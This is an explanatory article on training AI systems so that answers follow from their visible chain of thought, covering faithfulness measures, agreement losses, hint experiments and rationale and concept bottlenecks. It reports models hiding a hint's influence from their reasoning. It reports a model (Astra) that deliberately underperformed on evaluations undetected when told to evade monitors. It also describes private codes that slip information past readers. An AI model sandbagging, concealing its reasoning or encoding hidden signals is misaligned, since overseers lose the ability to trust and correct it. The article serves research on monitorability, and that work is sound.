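# Training AI models so that their outputs match what their visible reasoning alone would produce

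## What it means for an output to match the visible reasoning

A language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). By repeating this step, it can write whole documents. Developers now train many language models as reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length, in what researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the chain of thought is ordinary text, an overseer can read it to look for the reasons behind an answer or for signs that the model is about to cheat on its task.

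A model's answer does not have to come from its visible reasoning. When the model computes the answer, it can also draw on the question itself and on its activations, large arrays of internal numbers that no one can read as text. A chain of thought can therefore look sound and have little to do with the answer. Some training methods try to close this gap by penalizing any difference between what the whole model outputs and what follows from the readable text alone. Others build a bottleneck, a design in which the output can depend on the input only through the readable text. Researchers have tried this kind of training on small text classifiers as well as large reasoning models.

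### Two routes from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a single run of a reasoning model with three letters: P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. The prompt can affect the answer through the chain (P → C → A) or directly (P → A). Suppose a prompt contains an exam question and a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model weighs the remark in its chain of thought and the answer follows from that reasoning, the remark affected the answer through the chain. If the chain contains only ordinary algebra and the answer is B because of the remark, the effect was direct.

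The bypass is the direct influence on the answer that does not pass through the visible reasoning. The full model is the model as it normally runs, when both the visible reasoning and the bypass can affect the answer. The readable pathway computes an answer only from text that people can inspect, with every other input removed or blocked.

Jia and colleagues state their requirements for the chain in terms of uncertainty. The entropy of an answer, H(A), is the sum of −p(a) ln p(a) over the possible answers a. It is zero when one answer is certain. For four equally likely options it is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone has read the chain. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, as a drop in entropy. I(P;A|C) is the further drop when the same person, having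 read the chain, also sees the prompt:

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C)

A chain C is sufficient if H(A|C) is low, meaning that the chain largely determines the answer A. It is complete if I(P;A|C) is near zero, meaning that the prompt P adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the chain contains. It is necessary if changing C changes A. Necessity is a causal property, so an experimenter has to edit the chain and run the model again to test it, and can't establish it from a transcript alone.

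Each property can hold while the other two fail. Sufficiency holds alone when the chain clearly supports option D but the model follows the professor and answers B whatever the chain contains. The chain counts as sufficient because an outside reader is confident after reading it, even though the reader is confident of the wrong answer. Completeness holds alone when a model ignores everything and picks among four options at random. The prompt adds no information, but the chain leaves a reader unsure of the answer, and editing it has no effect. Necessity can hold alone when a question asks for the total number of pens in 17 boxes of 12 plus some loose pens. The chain computes 17 × 12 = 204 and stops, and the model adds the number of loose pens straight from the prompt. Changing 204 to 214 shifts the answer by ten, but no one could give the total from the chain alone.

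Jia and colleagues' claim that the three properties are logically independent needs a qualification. By the formula above, I(P;A|C) cannot exceed H(A|C), so a chain that leaves no doubt about the model's actual answer is automatically complete. The example with option D works only because the person or program reading the chain has expectations that differ from the model's own behaviour. Jia and colleagues likewise measure sufficiency from a separate reader's position, computing the entropy with a reference model because using the model that wrote the chain would be circular. They estimate the other two properties by blocking parts of the model's input and by tracing gradients.

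*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small models on synthetic chains, uses a stricter standard. A model reasons stepwise only if its last step gives the result that follows from the intermediate step alone, for every pairing of prompt and intermediate step, even when the two contradict each other. Ordinary transcripts contain few such contradictions, so a model can produce chains that agree with its answers every time and still be writing explanations after the fact.

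### The general objective

Ordinary training of reasoning models does little to rule out the direct route. In reinforcement learning on sampled answers, the developer gives the model a problem, draws several chains with their answers, scores each sample automatically on A alone, and adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in better-scoring samples become more probable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says that training treats the chain much as it treats activations, shaping it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the same process as a search for the chains most useful for getting a high reward. Useful chains often contain the real working, but the reward does not favour a chain for mentioning the professor.

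Methods that train for agreement add such a component. Nearly all of them fit one template:

total loss = task loss + λ · D(full model's output, readable pathway's output)

The task loss measures how badly the model does its job. D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up for agreement, and the product λD is the agreement term.

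The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and r over answers,

KL(p, r) = sum over a of p(a) · ln( p(a) / r(a) )

KL(p, r) measures how much more probable p makes an answer than r does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over answers drawn from p. It generally differs from KL(r, p).

When p is the full model and r is the readable pathway, this quantity is closely related to completeness. Averaged over prompts and chains, it equals I(P;A|C) plus the amount by which the readable pathway falls short of the best possible prediction from C. Neither part can be negative, so a small agreement term guarantees a small bypass in the informational sense. A large one may only mean that the readable pathway is bad at computing the answer from the text.

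Some objectives use the template's components to train for necessity instead. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) compares the model's answers after an intact chain and after a deliberately broken one. It subtracts λ times the KL divergence between them from the task loss, so training pushes the two answers apart.

Every version of the template involves four choices, and most of the differences between published methods come down to them.

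The designer must choose how to compute the output that the visible reasoning alone would produce. One can delete the prompt and run the model again on the reasoning, block the connections inside the network that lead from the prompt to the answer, or give the reasoning to another model. If a bottleneck makes the visible reasoning the only path to the answer, there is no need to compare this output with the model's actual output.

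The measured mismatch also depends on the choice of divergence. KL from the full model to the readable pathway grows without limit as the pathway's probability for an answer the full model favours approaches zero. KL in the reverse direction most heavily penalizes answers that the text supports and the full model avoids. Total variation, which for two options is the absolute difference in the probability given to either one, never exceeds 1, so it penalizes near-certain disagreement less.

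A less visible choice is which parts of the model receive the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes. The designer may let it reach the computation of the answer, the writing of the chain, the readable pathway, or all of them. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that in present models, each token comes from a sampling step that no gradient passes through. An agreement term applied to a finished chain therefore cannot directly change its wording. A designer who wants different text usually has to reward it through reinforcement learning.

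The last element is the reader, the model or person that computes or predicts the output from the readable text. If the reader is the same network that wrote the reasoning, or is trained alongside it, training can in principle produce a private code, in which readable-looking text carries information that the trained model can use but an outsider cannot. Using a frozen outside model or a human as the reader largely prevents this, but such a reader misses some legitimate inferences.

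### A hint, and three ways to agree

Return to the exam question, and suppose only options B and D are in play. The professor's remark moves the full model to a probability of 0.9 on B. The chain never mentions the remark and mostly argues for D, so that a reader who sees only the chain gives B a probability of 0.2. Then

KL(full, readable) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats

The divergence in the reverse order is about 1.36 nats, and the total variation is 0.7. All three measures are zero when the two probabilities are equal, and training can make them equal in more than one way.

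| Change in the model | Full model on B | Chain alone on B | KL (nats) | What an overseer learns about the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.15 | Nothing |
| It stops using the hint | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | There is no longer an influence to report |
| The chain discloses the hint and its weight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | That the answer rests on the professor's remark |
| The chain just adds "the answer is B" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Nothing |

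Only dropping the hint or disclosing it helps an overseer. The last row shows answer copying, where agreement rises because the text contains the answer but not the reasons for it. The agreement term does not distinguish this from disclosure, since D compares probabilities over answers and these are the same in both rows. The copied chain is also complete in the informational sense, because anyone who has read "the answer is B" learns nothing more about the answer from seeing the prompt.

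Which of these a training run produces depends partly on what the gradient can change. If the designer holds the chain and the reader fixed, the full model can only move from 0.9 toward 0.2, and the hint loses its influence. If the designer holds the full model's answer fixed and lets only the text change, the model cannot stop using the hint, so the only remaining options are disclosure and copying.

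The task loss also affects whether the model keeps using the hint. If the loss is −ln of the probability on the correct option, and the numbers above hold whether or not the professor is right, then keeping the hint gives a loss of 0.11 when the hint is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. Dropping the hint gives a loss of 1.61 when it is right and 0.22 when it is wrong. The two strategies have the same average loss when the hint is right 58 percent of the time. Above that rate, the task loss favors keeping the hint, and copying the answer into the text is a much smaller change than adding an honest account of why the model chose it.

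Faithfulness and monitorability are different properties of the chain, though they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the output. Monitorability, as OpenAI defines it, is a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint or cheated. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor can extract more from the same text. If the model mentions the professor's remark in its chain, claims to set it aside and then ends on B, the chain is unfaithful, but a competent monitor would flag it. A chain can also omit most of the network's internal computation and still contain the one fact a monitor needs. The agreement term does not directly measure either faithfulness or monitorability.

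Chains of thought often omit hints that changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, inserted six kinds of hint into 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are rough, since Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

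A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), used a simpler test. It searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model's answer followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of cases, such words appeared in the chain but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. The first figure is a good reason to read chains. The second probably understates how often neither text acknowledges the hint, because a word such as "pattern" or "source" can appear in a chain for other reasons.

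### How much models compute outside the text

Hints show that the direct route exists, and removing the chain is one way to measure how much a model can do by that route. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let open-weight reasoning models finish their chains, replaced each chain with filler, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by 0.52 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their remaining accuracy was 0.13 to 0.33, highest for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. On two years of the AIME, a harder mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 and 0.69.

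The reason is the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer sends text through a fixed stack of layers, and one pass through the stack (a forward pass) can perform many operations in parallel but only a bounded number in sequence. To do more steps in sequence, the model has to write a token and read it back as input. He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation with this limit on sequential steps can reach, and prove that a transformer without its chain of thought cannot exceed it, however it was trained.

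The test of the theorem used a task with a known ceiling, which was to multiply a long list of elements from a 60-member mathematical group in which the order of multiplication matters. Small transformers that wrote out the running product solved lists of up to 128 elements perfectly. Without these written steps, they scored between 0.015 and 0.019, about what blind guessing would give (1/60, or about 0.017). The ceiling for the mathematics contests is unknown, so the losses measured there fit the theory but were not predicted by it.

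These experiments show that models need the chain of thought to solve hard problems. They do not show that the chain contains all the reasoning behind an answer, and the proofs do not require the chain to be faithful or even legible. Erasing the chain also measures how well a model can answer directly when it has no chain to use, which may differ from how much it relies on that direct route when the chain is available.

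He and colleagues also kept only the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME and obtained accuracies of 13.3, 33.3 and 60.0 percent. The kept part already contained the answer in 15.8, 38.3 and 68.3 percent of cases. Shuffling the sentences of a full chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, while shuffling its individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain. On these problems, the model seems to produce its final answer mostly by picking out the sentence that gives the result. Answer copying is thus close to how chains normally end, so applying an agreement term to a finished chain may correct little, regardless of what led the model to write the sentence containing the answer.

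Other experiments show that models can do useful computation even when the text they are given or write before answering has no content. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 frontier models to answer immediately, with and without filler before the answer. The filler was the numbers 1 to 100 for every question. With it, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on products of two four-digit numbers. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 and 98.5 percent on the two tasks without a chain of thought or filler. Several models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, did not improve with the filler.

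In a variation, the system prompt instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to output "N/A" whenever the true product was odd. The model therefore had to determine whether the product was odd before writing an answer. It complied for 33.5 percent of odd products without filler and 44.5 percent with it, while its accuracy on even products stayed about the same. Filler produced no significant improvement on two harder conditions.

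Baherwani and colleagues present this as a demonstration of capability and do not claim that it would defeat a monitor in a realistic case. The mechanism is also somewhat uncertain. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit persisted when they blocked the filler's access to the question, so part of the benefit cannot come from extra work on the problem. The scores without filler are less open to doubt and matter more for estimating the bypass, because they show that a strong model can now do multi-step arithmetic in a single forward pass.

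Models, then, already need the text for long computations but not for short decisions. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish the necessity to think out loud, which holds for hard tasks, from a mere propensity to do so, which further training could remove. According to He and colleagues, a single pass can be expected to make decisions such as classification, routing and extraction, and following a professor's hint is surely no harder than those. Much of what an overseer would want to catch may also take only a short decision. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think it likely for those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

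How much serial computation a model can do outside its visible reasoning depends on its architecture. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest sequence of elementary operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest to 11,662 in the largest. In a standard transformer, this depth grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text. In a recurrent network, which passes internal state from one token to the next, it grows in proportion to the length of the text.

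Sheffield and colleagues use a refined version of the measure and find that depth has risen slowly across open-weight models. They warn that designs that reason in activations could raise it a great deal. One such design is the looped transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times. Fortune (2026) wrote that safety researchers were alarmed about looped transformers after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a new architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

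Depth is only a proxy, and Astra's chains of thought still became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that when instructed to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

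## Text classifiers that answer from selected words

Researchers built bottlenecks years before language models wrote out chains of thought. Their models classified short texts such as product reviews, and the readable text was a handful of words from the review. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most later work starts from. One network, the generator, reads the whole review and marks some of its words as the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only the marked words and predicts the rating. The training data contain reviews and ratings but no example rationales, so the generator has to learn which words to mark from how well the predictor does.

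### What the bottleneck guarantees

For each review, training minimizes

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

The λ₁ term keeps the rationale short, and the λ₂ term favours whole phrases over scattered words. The predictor learns by ordinary gradient descent. No gradient passes through the generator's yes-or-no choice of each word, so the generator learns by reinforcement learning on sampled selections, much as a reasoning model does on sampled chains of thought.

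Lei and colleagues describe a good rationale as one that leads to nearly the same prediction as the full review, but their training objective has no term for this agreement. It compares the prediction from the rationale only with the true rating.

They tested the method on beer reviews in which reviewers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. Human annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews covered each aspect. When the generator selected 14 percent of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96.3 percent of the selected words fell in sentences about appearance. With 7 percent of words selected, the figures were 95.1 percent for smell and 80.2 percent for palate. Choosing words by their attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a network's internal average, gave 80.6 percent for appearance, 88.4 percent for smell and 65.3 percent for palate.

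The design's main advantage is that an unselected word never enters the predictor, so it cannot contribute to the prediction. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this certification of exclusion in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Attention doesn't guarantee this, since a word with a low weight can still change the output.

The guarantee applies only once the selection is fixed. The generator reads the whole review, so a word it leaves out can still affect which words it picks. The review influences the answer only through the rationale, as a bottleneck requires, but the rationale can carry information through which words were picked rather than what they mean.

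### Degeneration

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give the example of a generator that selects a single comma from every negative beer review and a single full stop from every positive one. Almost any review contains both marks, so neither indicates whether the beer is good. Yet the predictor can read the label perfectly from this one-character rationale, because the generator has classified the review itself and passed the result to the predictor in code. This failure, known as degeneration, is an early form of the private codes that might arise in language-model reasoning.

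The training objective doesn't prevent the two networks from relying on a meaningless pattern. Both learn from the same prediction error, so if such a pattern happens to go with one label early in training, the predictor learns to use it, and training then pushes the generator to select it more often.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, looked for degeneration in practice. They extracted the passages about appearance from beer reviews, counted scores above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as positive, and trained Lei and colleagues' model to predict the label. They penalized the model whenever its rationale had more than three separate pieces or took up more than 20 percent of the words. The model tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". In a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only the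 beer's colour.

Most descriptions of appearance begin with colour, so colour words are nearly always available as signals. Yu, Chang and colleagues infer that the generator used some of them to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a classifier that read the full text. Their own method, described below, reached 80.4 percent and selected phrases such as "thick lacing". These results suggest such signalling but don't establish it, because colour may have some real connection with the score and the researchers did not decode the supposed signals.

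Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment in which the generator also received the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. On reviews covering several aspects, with 10 percent of words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1 to 87.1 percent, close to the 87.6 percent of a full-text classifier. But the explanations got worse, as the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1 to 68.4 percent. A generator that already has the label only needs to convey it through the words it selects.

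### Checking the words left behind

When the rationale is a code, the real evidence stays in the unselected words. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore added a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from everything the generator left out. The generator pays an extra penalty

max(loss on selected words − loss on the remaining words + h, 0)

This term is zero only if the remaining words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least the margin h. A rationale containing only a comma or a full stop would fail, because the complement predictor's input would still include the statement that the beer looked like swamp water.

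With this control, the generator that had access to the predicted label kept 86.2 percent accuracy, and its match with human annotations recovered to 85.7 percent. On the appearance-only reviews, a classifier given the leftover words dropped from 85.8 to 73.6 percent accuracy. That is still well above chance, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the rationale.

Complement control makes the generator include real evidence but does not make the predictor use it. A rationale could contain "pretty gross" and a comma, and the predictor could base its prediction on the comma alone.

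Chang and colleagues try to prevent the code more directly. Their system trains one generator on reviews that have a given label and a rival generator on reviews that do not, while a discriminator tries to tell the two sets of rationales apart. A comma is useless as a code here because the rival can find one just as easily. Their proof that this method favours meaningful words assumes that words occur independently of one another, which is not true of real sentences.

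### Interlocking and the A2R agreement term

A generator and predictor can also get stuck on a poor rationale that is not a code. The predictor trains only on what the generator selects, so it becomes accurate on those selections but not on other text. If the generator then selects better evidence, the predictor's error increases, and training pushes the generator back to its old selection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking.

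They illustrate it with a two-sentence review in which sentence 1 is the better evidence. If both networks settle on sentence 1, the loss is 1, and if both settle on sentence 2, it is 2. A predictor fitted to sentence 2 has a loss of 10 when it receives sentence 1, and one fitted to sentence 1 has a loss of 20 when it receives sentence 2.

Let π be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. The expected loss is 20 − 19π with the predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 2 + 8π with the other predictor. If training always uses the better of the two, the loss is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. A generator that starts at π = 0 and moves only in small steps that lower the loss will never reach π = 1.

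The problem is general because, for any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. Taking the lowest of these lines at each point gives a concave curve, which bulges upward and can have a local minimum at either end.

Soft attention gives every sentence a weight and passes a weighted blend to the predictor. Under certain assumptions, this makes the loss convex, which removes the hump. But the minimum usually lies between the two ends, where the predictor draws on both sentences, and the weaker sentence may even have the larger weight.

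Yu, Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called A2R (attention-to-rationale). The generator assigns an attention weight to each part of the review. The rationale predictor receives only the parts with the largest weights, up to a preset share of the text. The attention predictor encodes the full review, then applies the same attention weights to the result. A2R penalizes the difference between the two predictors' outputs.

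The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For output distributions p and r, let m be their average. Then

JS(p, r) = ½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(r, m)

The JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the exam hint example, the full model gave option B a probability of 0.9 and the chain alone gave it 0.2, so the JS divergence is about 0.28 nats. The paper uses it because its scale and gradients are similar to those of the other losses.

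Training then carries out two minimizations:

- The rationale predictor minimizes its own prediction loss + λ · JS.
- The generator and the attention predictor minimize the attention predictor's loss + λ · JS.

The generator receives no gradient from the rationale predictor. It learns through the attention predictor, which has access to the whole review. So if the rationale predictor comes to rely on the wrong sentence, its errors no longer directly reward the generator for selecting that sentence. The rationale predictor still has some indirect influence, because the JS term pulls the attention predictor towards its output. Yu, Zhang and colleagues say they block the gradient for stability, since the rationale predictor's signal to the generator would have to come from noisy random sampling.

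After training, they discard the attention predictor. The finished classifier is an ordinary bottleneck, and the agreement term only helps it learn to select a better rationale.

### How well A2R escapes

Yu, Zhang and colleagues induced interlocking on purpose in two ways. In the skewed setting, they first trained the rationale predictor for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the data) on only the first sentence of each review, which usually describes appearance. They then trained the whole system to predict smell or palate. In the biased setting, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, so that the mark matched the label 70, 75 or 80 percent of the time.

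The table gives the results for palate, where the correct rationale is almost never in the first sentence. F1 combines precision and recall against the words that human annotators marked, so it measures whether a rationale looks right to people and does not directly test how the predictor uses the rationale.

| Setting (palate) | Lei and colleagues: accuracy | Lei and colleagues: F1 | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 |
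|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, 10 epochs | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Skewed, 15 epochs | 77.1 | 1.3 | 80.9 | 27.7 |
| Skewed, 20 epochs | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |
| Biased, 70 percent | 83.9 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 50.1 |
| Biased, 75 percent | 80.0 | 0.6 | 82.8 | 47.9 |
| Biased, 80 percent | 82.0 | 0.6 | 83.6 | 43.5 |

In the last row, the two methods differ by less than two points in accuracy but by more than 40 in F1. The older model selected the first sentence in every test review, a failure that anyone judging the systems only by their predictions would have missed.

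A2R also failed after 20 epochs of skewed training. Setting λ to zero did not help (F1 was 2.2), although soft attention should in theory be immune to interlocking. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients were near zero.

The gains on unmodified reviews were smaller. F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, and hardly changed for appearance (72.8 to 72.9), where the researchers saw no severe interlocking. On movie reviews, F1 rose from 24.1 to 34.9. Results were reasonably stable for λ between 0.1 and 2. Starting with λ at zero and raising it to 1 over ten epochs made most results slightly worse.

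### Sharing the encoder

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) do without the additional predictor in *FR*. In their method, folded rationalization, the generator and the predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal vectors. Each has only a small output layer of its own.

To choose good rationales, the encoder must learn from full reviews which words matter. Ideally, it then represents all uninformative words alike, so a predictor built on the same encoder cannot distinguish a comma from a full stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any two rationales containing only uninformative words. They acknowledge a limitation, which is that the proof assumes a model that fits the data perfectly.

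FR reached an F1 of 52.9 in the skewed palate test with 20 epochs, where A2R scored 0.6. The comparison is inexact because A2R selected whole sentences and FR selected individual words. Liu, Wang and colleagues also reimplemented A2R to select words. This version scored 57.4 on ordinary palate reviews, below both Lei and colleagues' original method (65.5) and FR (67.0). A2R's advantage on palate therefore seems to depend on the unit of selection.

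Before joint training, they also taught the generator a code: it signaled the label by selecting or omitting the first word, and training continued until the signal was right about 75 percent of the time. Lei and colleagues' model then reached 87.6 percent accuracy but an F1 of only 8.8. FR reached 84.8 percent accuracy and an F1 of 51.0, so sharing the encoder weakened the code considerably. But FR's F1 was 67.0 without the planted code, and the proof doesn't cover a network that is still some way from the optimum.

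Complement control, A2R and FR all use information from outside the rationale. Complement control tests the words the generator leaves out, A2R compares the prediction made from the rationale with one made from the full text, and FR limits which distinctions the predictor can make. None of them checks whether an independent reader would draw the same conclusion from the selected words.

### Problems that remained in 2025

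*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the selection process can create a misleading correlation even in clean data, without the kind of correlation found in beer reviews, where smell and palate ratings rise and fall together. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the generator happens to select them more often from positive ones, a selected full stop predicts a positive label, though full stops in the original reviews do not predict the label. In symbols, P(Y|T) = P(Y) for label Y and pattern T, but P(Y|T, g) can differ from P(Y) because the generator g determines where T appears.

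To see how easily a predictor learns from such selections, they trained a generator to pick about 10 percent of the words, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 percent on the same fragments, which suggests the fragments contained little real sentiment.

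The 95 percent did not carry over to validation data, so some of it may come from memorization rather than from a correlation that the generator created. The 58 percent may also be too low, since a predictor trained on whole reviews has not been trained on fragments. Either way, a predictor that scores 95 percent on nearly meaningless words gives the generator very poor guidance about what to select.

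Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review, but genuine praise is harder to find there. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 prediction on whatever the attacker selects, so it stops treating the full stop as a sign of a positive review.

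When a review contains both praise and criticism, the attacker can pick out real evidence for the wrong label. Liu, Niu and colleagues prove that the predictor will still give a genuine positive phrase at least a 0.75 probability of being positive, provided such phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The remedy can therefore make the predictor less confident about good evidence.

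The attacker usually succeeded against Lei and colleagues' model without the remedy, but its success rate was near 50 percent with it. The model's F1 improved in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9 points. Adding the attacker to FR also raised its F1 in all nine, by up to 6.9 points, so FR's shared encoder had not removed the whole problem. Each of these results comes from a single random seed.

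Results got worse when Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the small recurrent networks of earlier work with BERT, a larger, pretrained transformer. On smell, F1 fell from 41.8 to 32.0 for Lei and colleagues' method and from 50.2 to 39.5 for FR. In 47.7 percent of test reviews, Lei and colleagues' method with BERT predicted correctly from a rationale that contained at most 20 percent of the words people had marked and was at least 30 percent punctuation, articles and similar tokens.

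Yuan and colleagues trace this to BERT's final layers, where the vectors for different words in a text become very similar, which makes it hard for a generator to separate evidence from filler. Their own method selects words using BERT's earlier layers and discards irrelevant words in stages. It also has a relative of the agreement term, a penalty that grows with the gap

loss when predicting from the rationale − loss when predicting from the full text

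This penalty compares how wrong the two predictions are, whereas A2R compares the predictions themselves. The complete method raised BERT's F1 on smell to 64.0. Without the penalty and the full-text training that goes with it, F1 was still 59.5, so most of the improvement came from changing how the generator selects words.

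## Image classifiers with a hidden channel beside named concepts

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to images, with a list of named features in place of selected words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one network to score a photograph for concepts people chose in advance, and a second network to predict the label from those scores alone. For a bird, the first network might give "black wings" 0.95 and "curved beak" 0.10, and the second uses 112 such scores to predict one of 200 species. Because the label depends only on the scores, a user can change it by correcting them. A radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is an artefact can set its score to zero, and the model will recompute the arthritis severity.

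### Why the bottleneck costs accuracy

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks:

- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a concept predictor that is already finished.
- In joint training, both networks minimize the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so errors in the label can reshape the concept scores.

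On birds, the error was 24.0 percent with independent training, 24.3 percent with sequential training and 19.9 percent with joint training, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error. Radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to grade arthritis, so that list probably contains most of what matters for grading, whereas the 112 bird attributes leave out much of what distinguishes the birds.

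A bottleneck can match an ordinary network only if the image X contains no information about the label Y beyond what the concepts C provide, or I(Y;X|C) = 0. This is the completeness condition for a chain of thought, with the true label in place of the model's answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where it fails. The paper's clothing dataset has eight broad concepts, one of which, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A classifier given the true concepts was right 60.00 percent of the time, compared with 92.68 percent for an ordinary network.

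The usual remedy is a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the model computes from the image and passes to the label predictor along with the concepts. Adding one raised the accuracy of Kalampalikis and colleagues' clothing model from 57.10 to 92.43 percent. But a side channel is designed to bypass the concepts, and ordinary training does not limit how much of the prediction comes from the unlabelled numbers.

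### Default mode and bottleneck mode

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, apply an agreement term to this problem almost exactly as the general template describes it. They first show that the existing models all fit one formula. For an image x, concepts c, side channel z and label y,

p(y|x) = sum over c and z of p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

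This is default mode, the full model. Bottleneck mode, the readable pathway, replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. The label predictor still receives a value for z, but that value carries no information about the image. The designer can either learn p(z) or compute it by averaging p(z|x) over the training images.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes predict the same label. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to say how far a score measured on n independent test items may lie from the true one:

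P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Their worked example gives the wrong 95 percent confidence interval, 58 to 62 percent, for a measured score of 60 percent on 1,000 items. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 55.7 to 64.3 percent. A margin of 2 points would need about 4,600 items. The error does not affect their experiments, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the score as a guarantee.

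For training, they maximize the following sum over the examples:

log p(y|c,x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · DIV(default mode, bottleneck mode)

The first two terms reward correct labels and correct concepts. DIV can be any divergence, such as total variation or a symmetric version of KL, and β corresponds to λ in the template. The penalty and the score can give conflicting results for a single image. If default mode gives a label a probability of 0.9 and bottleneck mode gives it 0.6, the predictions match, so SIS counts full agreement even though the total variation is 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the total variation is only 0.02, but SIS counts a disagreement.

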